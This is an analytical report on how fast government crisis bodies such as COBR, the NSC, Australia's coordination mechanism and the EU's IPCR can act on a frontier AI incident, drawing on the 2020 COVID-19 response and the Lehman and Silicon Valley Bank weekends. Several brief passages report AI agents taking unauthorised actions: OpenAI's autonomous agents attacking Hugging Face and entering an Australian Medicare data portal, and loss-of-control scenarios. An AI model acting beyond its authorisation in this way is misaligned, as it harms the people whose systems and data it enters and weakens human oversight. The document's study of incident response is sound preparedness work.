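# Can government crisis coordination respond fast enough to a frontier AI incident?

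## What crisis coordination machinery is and how its speed can be measured

Crisis coordination machinery consists of the standing committees, councils, crisis cells and plans that government departments use to act together in an emergency. Britain has COBR, a crisis meeting of ministers and officials named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The United States has the National Security Council (NSC), Australia has the National Coordination Mechanism, and the European Union has the Integrated Political Crisis Response. In 2026 governments had to deal with several incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. Whether the existing machinery can respond to a worse incident in time depends on which steps take up the hours or weeks between the first sign of trouble and an effective response.

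Governments divide their work by subject, but emergencies involve several subjects at once. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals concerns the health ministry, the police, the intelligence agencies and, if a foreign state is responsible, the diplomats. Each has part of the information and some of the powers needed to respond. The Trump administration's directive on how the NSC works, *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), rests on this reasoning. It states that security threats "often do not fit neatly into the categories" that single agencies handle, and that adversaries exploit this.

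Britain and Australia also decide in advance who will be in charge, by naming a lead agency to run the response to a given kind of emergency. In Britain, the Treasury leads on disruption to critical financial services because it already makes the policy and has the expertise. The lead can change partway through. In a serious flood, the environment department runs the response and the local government department runs the recovery. The UK government accepts in *The Amber Book* (2025), its crisis management manual, that in rare cases it will be unclear who should lead, such as when a fuel shortage turns into public disorder. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, then coordinates until the prime minister's office confirms a lead. An AI incident could easily be one of these cases, since the technology ministry, the cyber agency and whichever department suffered the damage would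 all have some claim to lead.

### Four coordinating bodies

COBR is the top tier of the UK's three-tier emergency response. Local responders handle most emergencies alone. A lead department steps in when the effects spread or a locality cannot cope, and COBR is for crises that department cannot coordinate. The prime minister's office decides whether to activate COBR, on the advice of the Cabinet Office and the lead department, and the Cabinet Office sends out the calling notice. The UK government tells its officials that, when in doubt, it is generally better to activate COBR and stand it down later. COBR has no fixed membership, and the mix of ministers, officials, scientific advisers and operational staff who attend depends on the crisis. Officials normally hold a preparatory meeting on their own first. The chair is usually the prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the minister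 from the lead department.

Decisions that ministers agree at COBR bind the whole government because COBR is a cabinet committee. However, it has no statutory powers, which belong to the individual ministers who attend. For example, under the appendices to the UK government's *The Amber Book*, the lead department drafts and implements any emergency regulations, while the Cabinet Office coordinates the views of other departments through cabinet or COBR. In its March response to the Covid-19 inquiry, the UK government (2026) added that officials have now drafted an operating plan for each catastrophic risk, covering which structures to set up and how to make decisions.

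Ministers' schedules can delay a COBR meeting. Officials may meet without ministers when a situation requires it, according to *COBR (COBRA)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. Meetings also take up staff time. The Institute for Government quotes Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, who warned against operational staff "running around servicing meetings" without achieving anything. Calling COBR early therefore clearly saves time, but it is less clear that calling it often does.

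The American system has more layers. The National Security Act of 1947 created the NSC to advise the president, who chairs it. Its members under the January 2025 directive include the vice president, the attorney general, the national security advisor and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and energy. Below it is the Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials meet, normally without the president. The national security advisor convenes and chairs it. The Deputies Committee consists of officials one rank down, under the principal deputy national security advisor, and is meant to make sure an issue is ready for decision before it goes to the higher levels.

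The principals can set priorities and issue guidance only if every voting member present agrees or abstains. One formal objection sends the question to the full NSC. The principals can also settle matters that a statute or the president has already assigned to one of them. The council is advisory, and legal authority stays with the president and the heads of agencies. But because the president chairs the council, advice and decision can happen in the same meeting, which helps when time is short.

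Australia's National Coordination Mechanism is a meeting of senior officials. A deputy head of the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) convenes and chairs it, sometimes jointly with the prime minister's department. Federal agencies, states and territories, companies and charities can all attend. Under the Australian Government's Crisis Management Framework, a state or a company may also ask for a meeting, but NEMA decides whether to hold one. The mechanism reports to the National Security Committee of Cabinet, where ministers can make urgent decisions at short notice. NEMA's *National Coordination Mechanism* page describes it as a "collaboration tool", which is fair because it has no legal powers. Even in an extreme crisis, other agencies and ministers remain responsible for the consequences in their own sectors.

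The EU's arrangement has to coordinate governments as well as departments. The member state holding the six-month presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet, decides whether to activate it, and any other member state may request activation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* (2018) provides for two modes. In information-sharing mode, EU staff compile reports on the situation. In full activation, the presidency also convenes an informal roundtable to prepare response measures. It invites the European Commission, the EU's diplomatic service, the office of the president of the European Council and, as needed, affected states and experts. The roundtable drafts proposals and the Council decides on them. The Council of the European Union's *IPCR working methods under the Swedish Presidency* (2023) states that the roundtable is not "a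 decision-making forum".

Activation dates give a first idea of how quickly crisis coordination starts. According to the Council of the European Union's page *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the French presidency fully activated the IPCR over Ukraine on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's invasion. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, the Spanish presidency began monitoring on 16 October and moved to full activation on 19 October, twelve days after the attacks. Individual governments could act sooner on their own.

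None of the four bodies gives its participants new powers. A crisis meeting can help them agree faster, but it is of limited use if nobody present has the authority to order what is needed. In an AI incident, that could mean authority over a private developer, and whether any official has it depends on statute.

### What counts as a frontier AI incident

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI models causes, enables or comes close to causing serious harm. A person may misuse the model, a thief may steal it, or the model may take an action that nobody authorised. Unauthorised actions are most likely with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools and often the internet.

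The definition includes near misses because measuring response time only from confirmed harm would leave out the period when a response could do the most good. Existing law is mostly narrower. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in most cases require reporting only after harm has occurred. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

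When an ordinary software fault crashes a booking system, users notice at once and engineers can usually trace the defect. A private company is usually the first to know of a frontier AI incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous model, found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders. Governments may then wait a long time to hear. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that OpenAI took months to disclose that its agents had got into an Australian Medicare data portal.

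The company may not have the whole picture either. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or get help with a biological weapon, but be unable to see what happens next because the harm occurs outside its systems. They propose escalating before any harm is confirmed if the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage.

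The cause and intent of an incident can also be unclear. In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by unknown autonomous agents. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own models, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). From the first public statement alone, an official could not have told whether the incident was a crime, a hostile state's act or a laboratory accident, which call for different lead agencies.

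AI incidents may also differ in speed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* contrasts industrial accidents, which unfold over hours or days, with AI failures that could spread across networks in minutes. This is an argument about what could happen, and a stolen model or a slow fraud might instead take months to cause harm.

### The response clock

The response clock runs from the start of an incident to effective action. It has six stages:

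1. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
2. Notification: whoever first knows, often a company, tells a government body.
3. Recognition: officials see that the event is serious enough to need more than routine handling.
4. Convening: the people who must decide come together.
5. Decision: they choose what to do.
6. Execution: someone carries out the decision and it takes effect.

Public health has a simpler version, the 7-1-7 target, which dates from July 2021. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes the target as detecting a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notifying the authorities within one day of detection, and having early response measures in place within seven days of notification.

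Thailand's results support timing each stage separately. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events there between January 2024 and June 2025. Officials met the target for detection in 85% of events, for notification in 73% and for response in 83%, but they met all three in only half of the events. That is close to the rate expected if delays at each stage were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83, or about 52%). With six stages, each independently on time in 90% of cases, the whole sequence would run on time in only 53%.

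The weakest stage also varies by type of event. For dangerous communicable diseases, Thai officials were on time with 95% of notifications and 99% of responses, but only 71% of detections. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a separate review of five countries, reports that the median event took six days to detect, zero to notify and eight to bring under early response measures. Bottlenecks were most common at the subnational level, including in health facilities, so faster crisis meetings in cabinet would have done little to remove them.

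The 7-1-7 target puts everything after notification into one interval. That is too coarse for crisis machinery, because officials can leave a report unaddressed for weeks and then convene within an hour. Recognition is probably the weakest of the later stages for AI at present, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Convening can sometimes be skipped under pre-delegated authority, where a government authorizes a named official or an automatic rule in advance to act in an emergency without a meeting.

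Measuring response speed requires some judgement about when the crisis began. The UK government distinguishes rapid-onset crises, which arrive with little or no notice, from rising-tide crises, which build over days, weeks or months. A cyberattack on the health system has a fairly definite start, but two analysts could reasonably date the start of an epidemic abroad weeks apart.

### When a response is fast enough

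A response is fast enough if it takes effect before avoidable harm becomes irreversible. Harm is avoidable if a government could have prevented it by acting quickly enough. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers: whether responders can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems, and restore society to its earlier state. A government might be in time for one of these and too late for another. The definition sets no standard number of hours, and the time available in past emergencies has ranged from minutes to months.

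For harms that spread, such as an infection or self-copying malicious software, a simple formula gives the price of delay. If the harm doubles every *d* hours or days, then a delay of *T* contains *T*/*d* doublings, and the harm grows from its initial level $H_0$ to

$$H(T) = H_0 \times 2^{T/d}$$

An outbreak that doubles every three days grows fourfold during a six-day delay, but only about 6% during a six-hour delay. If something doubles every hour instead, it grows 64-fold in those six hours. An afternoon spent arranging a crisis meeting therefore does far more damage when harm doubles hourly.

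The formula also gives the time available to respond. If responders could still cope with ten times the initial harm, they have about 3.3 doubling times to act. That is ten days if the harm doubles every three days, and three hours and twenty minutes if it doubles every hour. Meeting a target doesn't guarantee that the response is fast enough. If responders took the full fifteen days that 7-1-7 allows, an outbreak that doubled every three days would have grown 32-fold.

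Exponential growth describes only the early part of a spread. Growth slows as the infection or software runs out of new victims or people change their behaviour, so the formula overstates the harm from long delays. Officials also need an estimate of *d* to use the formula, and they may not have one in the first hours.

Doubling time does not apply to one-off harms, such as the theft of a model's weights. Responders may prevent the loss entirely if they stop the transfer before it finishes, but after that the thief already has the copy. The thief's later use of the model may cause harm that spreads, and that harm would have its own doubling time.

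## COVID-19 in early 2020: from first warning to lockdown

Britain went into lockdown on 23 March 2020, 83 days after the first official reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. COBR first met about the virus 24 days after those reports, a week before Britain confirmed its first cases. Crisis coordination therefore began fairly promptly, and most of the delay came after it had begun.

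Most of what is known about those weeks comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the former judge Baroness Heather Hallett. Its Module 1 report (July 2024) covers planning before the pandemic, and its Module 2 report (November 2025) covers political decisions during it.

### January and February: early meetings, late recognition

Chinese authorities reported a cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, and scientists had published the virus's genome by 11 January. The UK Government's *Chapter 1*, a technical account of how scientists came to understand the virus, describes the speed of this international exchange of information as impressive. But China did not publicly confirm the most important fact for governments, that the virus was passing between people, until 20 January.

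The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives ministers a single source of scientific advice, held a precautionary meeting on 22 January. COBR met at noon on 24 January. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, chaired the meeting (minutes in *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak (M) (1)*, Cabinet Office, 2023). Those present included the secretaries of state for Wales and Northern Ireland, and junior ministers from the foreign office and the local government department. COBR agreed a "trigger level" and a set of actions from a paper on when Britain should escalate its response, according to the Cabinet Office's record of the decisions (2024).

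Britain therefore had agreed triggers from the first meeting, but the prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair COBR until 2 March, 38 days later. Clear thresholds would still be worth having for AI incidents, where few exist, but the British case suggests that a threshold works only if crossing it requires someone to take a specific action.

Hancock chaired the January and February meetings because his department led on pandemics. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, called this model "fatally flawed" for a pandemic, because a pandemic affects nearly every department at once and so needs the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office to drive the response. Hancock told the Inquiry that his department had been doing work that other departments or the centre should have done. However, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had written in his notes that Hancock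 was "desperate to own & lead" the response in January, and a minister who wants to lead the response has little reason to ask the centre to take over.

Hallett's statement accompanying the findings called February 2020 "a lost month". The *Module 2 Report* says that the Cabinet Office should have taken over sooner and that Johnson should have chaired COBR by 18 February, thirteen days before he did. This probably would not have brought the lockdown forward by thirteen days, since three more weeks passed after Johnson first chaired it. The case for involving him earlier is that only the prime minister could have made every department treat the virus as urgent.

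Ministers also had little information to work from. From 24 January, officials gave them a standard briefing, the commonly recognised information picture, which at first contained little data or insight. A daily cross-government situation report followed on 4 February. A basic dashboard replaced both on 16 March, and an interactive version was ready on 24 March, the day after the lockdown. Hallett found that the Cabinet Office had lacked the capability to build one at the start of the year.

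### The plan was for influenza

Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report* that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, although many ministers and officials believed in early 2020 that it was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, dealt with influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Britain had therefore done little planning for mass testing, national contact tracing or a lockdown.

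The government had considered diseases other than influenza, but as much smaller problems. In the 2017 edition of its public risk register, it envisaged between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths from an emerging infectious disease. An official using those categories in January 2020 would have classed the new coronavirus as an emerging infectious disease.

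This partly explains why recognition took so long. Officials could see the outbreak and were meeting about it regularly, but the available plan gave them no early action that might have prevented a large epidemic. It also means that the failure began years before the first warning. Even if COBR had moved faster, it could not have produced a testing system in February that nobody had planned or paid for.

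### March: from advice to law

The government published an action plan on 3 March whose first two stages were to contain the virus and then to delay its spread. On 12 March it moved to the second stage, told people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days and stopped routine testing outside hospitals. On 16 March, Johnson asked everyone to avoid non-essential contact and to work from home if they could. An influential forecast from Imperial College London that day estimated that around half a million people could die if Britain did very little. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed on 20 March, and on 23 March Johnson ordered people to stay at home. The regulations that made the order enforceable in England took effect three days later.

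COBR decided to lock down, and the full Cabinet discussed the decision only after the public announcement. Once ministers had decided, convening meetings and carrying out decisions took days at most. The longer delay ran from 2 March, when the prime minister was chairing COBR and scientists already thought sustained spread in Britain was likely, to 16 March, when the first measures aimed at the whole population began.

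Hallett accepts that the lockdown was necessary by the time it came. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four UK governments had and had not done. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that voluntary distancing and household isolation before 16 March might have avoided a lockdown altogether. On this view, delay led to more deaths and left ministers with only the most drastic option.

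### What a week was worth

SAGE's estimate of the doubling time fell in the week when ministers were deciding how to respond. On 16 March it thought UK cases might be doubling every five to six days. By 23 March it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days.

Under the growth formula, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2.2 to 2.6 at the slower rate and by 3.4 to 5 at the faster one. The mistake also makes officials think they have more time than they do. If hospitals could cope with ten times as many patients as they had on a given day, an official who believed the first estimate would have expected them to run out of beds in 17 to 20 days. Under the second estimate, they would run out in 10 to 13 days. That leaves almost no time for deliberation, because people who are already infected keep arriving at hospital for a week or two after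 restrictions begin.

In the best-known estimate of the deaths caused by delay, Hallett put the effect of locking down a week earlier at 48% fewer deaths in England's first wave, or about 23,000. Her estimate rests on evidence from the Imperial epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and on a 2021 paper by Edward Knock and colleagues. They fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to English data, including hospital admissions and deaths, then reran it with earlier restrictions. Estimated first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400, which implies between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths avoided. The central estimate is below the 70 to 80% reduction that the formula gives at the faster doubling time, probably because the formula leaves out everything that was already slowing the spread.

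The Inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the 48% figure. In a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty. It also confirmed with Ferguson that the model had both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March starting a week earlier, whereas the summary had attributed the whole effect to the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report says "could have". He also said that Hallett's conclusion on timing rested on all the evidence rather than on one model alone.

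The second objection matters more than the wording. If both sets of measures move, the 23,000 is an estimate of the lives that would have been saved by starting the whole response a week earlier. We cannot infer from it how many of those lives a legal order would have saved without the earlier advice.

Some statisticians doubt that the legal order was needed. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, examine whether full stay-at-home lockdowns were necessary to reverse waves of infection in several European countries, and they criticise epidemic models for ignoring most of the variation between individuals. People with many contacts tend to catch a virus early, and once they are immune the epidemic slows sooner than a model of identical people would predict. Wood has also argued from the timing of deaths that infections in Britain were probably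 falling before 23 March. Deaths in English hospitals peaked on 8 April, only 16 days after the lockdown, while fatal cases typically took three weeks or more from infection to death. Knock and colleagues found instead that only the national lockdown consistently brought the epidemic under control. The two sides disagree about the timing of a turning point within a single week, and infection dates reconstructed from deaths are imprecise.

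If Wood is right, the measures of 16 March did most to reduce infections, and the lockdown order of 23 March added less than Hallett supposes. The delay would still have done harm, because the critical decision would then be the one to issue strong advice, which Britain should have made sooner.

A week's delay in whatever stopped the epidemic probably mattered, because the epidemic was doubling every few days, but a more radical criticism is that timing made little difference. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by about 3% on average, and a cross-country study in which countries that acted earlier did not have lower excess deaths. These comparisons are weak evidence about Britain in March 2020 because they average over countries with different restrictions, at different points in their epidemics, where people were also changing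 their behaviour voluntarily.

Cost is a better reason to hesitate. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's measures saved at most about 3 million years of life, at a conservative cost of £1 trillion in borrowing and lost output. Each year of life saved therefore cost around £330,000, more than ten times the £30,000 threshold that the health service usually applies to new medicines. This figure covers the entire response, and they accept that some of the cost would have arisen under any policy. An earlier lockdown might also have been shorter and cheaper. But the calculation shows why ministers wanted to be confident before they acted, and why a rule that triggered such measures automatically would be hard to defend.

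### Why Britain replaced COBR during 2020

By March, officials worried that COBR could not "bear the weight" of an effort that now involved the whole government. Hallett found that COBR suits short, acute emergencies and that Britain had no established structure to replace it when an emergency lasted for months. There was also no plan for identifying when to make the switch. Officials had to design the replacement in the same fortnight that ministers were deciding whether to impose a lockdown.

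On 13 March the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, advised Johnson to set up four Ministerial Implementation Groups, for healthcare, public services, the economy and international issues. The groups began work on 16 March with authority to take collective decisions. Johnson also held a daily strategy meeting at 9.15, where their chairs could raise problems.

The groups had two basic defects. Their subjects overlapped, so they duplicated work and intruded on each other's decisions. Each was also chaired by the minister whose department it was supposed to scrutinise, which Michael Gove, then the Cabinet Office minister, described as letting a department "mark its own homework". Hancock chaired the healthcare group, which left little opportunity to question his department's supply of ventilators and protective equipment at a time when people in the prime minister's office were worried that the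 department was overwhelmed.

The problems were apparent within weeks, and a review in May recommended two cabinet committees instead. The Covid-19 Operations Committee (Covid-O), usually chaired by Gove, handled delivery and first met on 29 May. The Covid-19 Strategy Committee (Covid-S), chaired by Johnson, set the overall approach and first met on 4 June. A dedicated taskforce in the Cabinet Office prepared their decisions. COBR stopped meeting regularly after May, and the two committees lasted until September 2022.

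Hallett judged the new arrangement more effective, but Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that the small taskforce and committees missed the balancing arguments that other departments would have supplied. The "Quad", a group of four senior ministers formed while Johnson was ill in April, settled several major questions before any formal committee considered them. The full Cabinet often approved decisions that others had already made, sometimes just before the announcement.

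Hallett suggests that involving fewer people may have slowed decisions. Johnson might have found decisions easier and acted earlier if he had used the Cabinet as more than a formality, though this is speculative. She also accepts that involving such a large Cabinet in the first days of an acute emergency would risk slowing the response. She proposes starting with COBR and then transferring to separate strategy and operations groups, with real Cabinet involvement once there is time for it. The Institute for Government agreed that COBR was badly suited to a long crisis but thought the recommendations lacked detail about the structures.

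Two other episodes show how much crisis coordination depended on particular people. Northern Ireland decided to activate its central crisis arrangements on 16 March, but by the next day only one person had volunteered to operate the hub, which did not open until 26 March. The head of the civil service there had no power to order staff to work in it. In London, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, deputised for Johnson during his illness in April with no written guidance. Hallett attributed the continuity of decision-making to luck, since the biggest decision had already been taken. If Johnson had been in hospital in mid-March, the lockdown could have been delayed further.

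### The United States and Taiwan

Three governments brought their coordinating bodies into operation within nine days of each other, and then had very different years.

| | Coordinating body starts | First nationwide distancing measures for the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 20 January (day 20) | No general lockdown in 2020 |
| United Kingdom | 24 January (day 24) | Advice on 16 March (day 76); legal order announced on 23 March (day 83) |
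| United States | 29 January (day 29) | Federal guidelines on 16 March (day 76) |

American critics often blame a reorganisation of the NSC staff. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration created an NSC directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 John Bolton, the national security advisor, merged it into a larger directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Defenders said the experts stayed and the work continued. Critics replied that the White House had lost a senior official whose only job was pandemics. The merger may have weakened preparation, but it did not obviously delay the warning, since NSC staff were among those pressing for restrictions on travel from China in January 2020.

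A more telling precedent was Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that the US health department ran between January and August 2019. In the scenario, a new influenza virus began in China, reached Chicago with returning travellers and killed 586,000 Americans. Nineteen federal departments and agencies and twelve states took part. The exercise exposed confusion about who was in charge. The health department was supposed to lead but lacked the money to act and clear authority over other agencies. States also struggled to find out how to get supplies from the federal government.

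Leadership of the US federal response changed twice in seven weeks. The White House announced a coronavirus task force on 29 January 2020, with the health secretary, Alex Azar, as chair. President Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge on 26 February, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over the operational lead on 19 March.

The United States failed most clearly at detection. Regulators authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 4 February, but many state laboratories could not get the kits to work properly. Regulators waited until 29 February to let qualified laboratories use their own tests before receiving formal authorisation. For most of that month, the task force met without a reliable measure of how far the virus had spread.

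Better detection would not have been enough, because the president had already recognised part of the danger. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than a severe flu, but he kept telling the public it was under control. If the American response is timed from when the president privately understood this, the longest delay was at the decision stage.

Taiwan acted before it knew whether the virus spread between people. Early on 31 December, an official at its disease control agency noticed an online post about the cases in Wuhan. The same day, health officers began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. The government opened its Central Epidemic Command Center on 20 January, a day before confirming its first case. The health minister took command on 23 January, and the next day the government banned exports of masks. By 27 January it had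 linked travel records to the national health insurance database so doctors could see which patients had recently been to Wuhan.

This was possible because Taiwan had strengthened its laws and institutions after the 2003 SARS outbreak. The command centre could direct several ministries, and its staff had plans to work from. Checking passengers was also cheap and easy to reverse, so officials did not need to be certain before they began. None of the six stages failed badly in early 2020, and Taiwan ended the year with seven recorded Covid-19 deaths.

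Britain could not have matched this by copying the airport checks. Genetic sequencing later traced most of the virus's arrivals in Britain to Spain, France and Italy, so screening passengers from Wuhan would have missed them. Taiwan also had fresh memories of SARS and a population willing to wear masks. It would be easier to copy Taiwan in having a first step ready that causes little disruption, and an official allowed to take it. For AI, the equivalent might be asking a developer to preserve its logs or suspend one agent's internet access. Such steps would be much easier to order on weak evidence than the withdrawal of a model.

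### What Britain changed afterwards

The Cabinet Office opened a National Situation Centre in 2021 to give ministers the live data they had lacked. In 2022 it split its emergency secretariat in two, with a COBR Unit for immediate crises and a Resilience Directorate for longer-term planning. In its reply to the Module 1 report, the UK Government (2025) kept lead departments for most emergencies but gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role in those that affect the whole system. Hallett had recommended going further and abolishing the lead department model for such emergencies. The UK government has since drafted operating plans for catastrophic risks, so officials should at least not have to set up new committees during a catastrophe.

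Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was Britain's first national pandemic exercise in almost a decade. Thousands of people from government, the health service and local emergency bodies in all four nations worked through three phases of a fictional outbreak of a new disease: its emergence, attempts to contain it, and attempts to limit the damage after containment failed. This design improved on Exercise Cygnus, the 2016 influenza exercise, which began with the epidemic near its peak and so could not test any of the early decisions that went wrong in 2020.

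Even so, Pegasus was probably a better test of how the government meets and makes decisions than of how it recognises a crisis. Participants knew from the invitation that they were dealing with a pandemic, whereas ministers in February 2020 had to work that out while most of the government was busy with other work. Cygnus had also concluded that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic, and the government had not finished acting on its lessons when Covid-19 arrived more than three years later.

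## Bank failures in 2008 and 2023: decisions made over a weekend

A bank can run out of money in a day or two, so officials who deal with failing banks often have to reach a decision between Friday evening and Monday morning. American officials faced such a weekend in September 2008 with the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which they failed to save from bankruptcy, and in March 2023 with Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors lost nothing. They worked about equally fast both times. The main differences were what the law allowed them to do and whether anyone outside the group could block it.

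### The Lehman weekend

Lehman had invested heavily in property that was losing value, and it relied on loans that lenders could refuse to renew from one day to the next. Officials had worried about Lehman since March 2008, when the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank) lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank smaller than Lehman. After that, monitors from the New York Fed, the regional branch that deals with Wall Street, tracked Lehman's cash from inside the bank.

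Despite these preparations, officials did not know who was on the other side of Lehman's derivatives contracts, and they hesitated to ask because the request might "spook the market", according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the report on the crisis that Congress commissioned from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. On 5 September, ten days before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, they were still arranging to write the "playbook" for a failing investment bank that the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, had been asking for.

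On Tuesday 9 September 2008, a potential Korean investor withdrew and Lehman's shares fell 45% (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers*, 2010). The next day, New York Fed staff drafted a plan, according to original documents described in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). They proposed to gather the heads of the big banks by Friday, giving them no more than two hours' notice to limit leaks. The bankers would have until Asian markets opened, on Sunday night New York time, to find a way to recapitalise Lehman so that it could wind down in an orderly way. The staff also wanted to set a maximum for Fed lending and keep the figure from the bankers.

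On Friday evening, Paulson met the chief executives at the New York Fed with its president, Timothy Geithner, and Christopher Cox, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised Lehman. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, stayed in Washington in case he had to convene its board to approve an emergency loan. Paulson told the bankers that the government would not contribute any money. He wanted them to help finance a takeover of Lehman and to plan for its bankruptcy in case that failed. The head of Citigroup asked whether they would also discuss AIG, a giant insurer that had told the New York Fed that day it might run out of cash within five to ten days. Geithner replied that they should focus on Lehman.

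Lehman had two possible buyers, Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. Bank of America wanted the government to take about $65 billion of assets off Lehman's books, and when Paulson refused, it turned to buying Merrill Lynch, another investment bank, instead. By Sunday morning, Lehman's rivals had agreed to finance the assets that Barclays did not want. Valukas puts their offer at $20 billion or more, while Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's general counsel, puts it at about $30 billion in *Too Big to Fail*.

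The deal then failed over a guarantee. The New York Fed wanted Barclays to stand behind Lehman's trades from the day the deal was signed until it closed, because other firms would otherwise stop trading with Lehman. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote before giving such a guarantee, which would have taken a month or two. Britain's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), could have waived the vote but called that unprecedented, and said it had first heard of the guarantee on Saturday night. John Gieve, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the Taipei Times (2009) that he had thought the whole idea "crackers". The Bank, the FSA and the British Treasury all believed that any guarantee should come from the Americans, according to Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*. Alistair Darling, the chancellor of the exchequer, later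 said he had vetoed the purchase because British taxpayers would in effect have been underwriting an American bank.

American officials lost time here. They knew from the Bear Stearns deal that a buyer would have to give a guarantee, so when Geithner spoke to the FSA's chairman on Thursday, he could have asked whether Barclays was able to provide one. Darling would probably still have refused, but the Americans would have had two more days to prepare for a bankruptcy.

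On Sunday afternoon, officials told Lehman's executives that the company should file for bankruptcy that night, although no regulator had the power to order it. When Cox and Baxter called the board to press for a quick decision, the directors asked whether this was an instruction. The two men conferred and replied that the decision belonged to the board. The directors asked again, and the men conferred again before saying the government had already made its position clear. Lehman filed early on Monday 15 September.

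The incomplete preparation also affected what happened next. The Fed lent Lehman's New York trading arm $20 billion to $28 billion a day for three days, which kept it open until Barclays bought much of it. Nobody lent to the London arm, which went into administration at once and froze its customers' positions. New York Fed officials had not known that the London arm relied on the parent company for all its cash.

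### Did the Fed have the power to save Lehman?

Fed officials have said ever since that the law prevented a rescue of Lehman. Before October 2008 the Treasury could not put capital into an investment bank. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances", but only with security that satisfied the regional Reserve Bank making the loan. Baxter argued that the Fed could not take over the guarantee from Barclays, because the guarantee would have been unsecured and unlimited. He added that if the Fed had lent to Lehman's parent company, the money would have gone straight to creditors who were pulling their money out.

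The economist Laurence Ball disputes this. Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, begins with a worst case. At realistic prices Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and roughly the same amount of debt, but $115 billion of that debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. If every other creditor had demanded payment at once, Lehman would have needed

$$570 - 115 = 455 \text{ billion dollars}$$

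and could have offered $570 billion of collateral, about 25% more than the loan. Ball also estimates what Lehman was likely to need. He concludes that $88 billion would have kept it open for weeks or months, and that it had at least $131 billion of assets acceptable to a facility that the Fed already ran for investment banks.

The worst-case calculation assumes that the Fed would have accepted every asset at Ball's valuation, and a further fall of a fifth in the assets' value would have wiped out the cushion. The $88 billion estimate is more persuasive because the Fed accepted similar collateral from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley soon afterwards. Ball had years to study the documents, far longer than the weekend the officials had.

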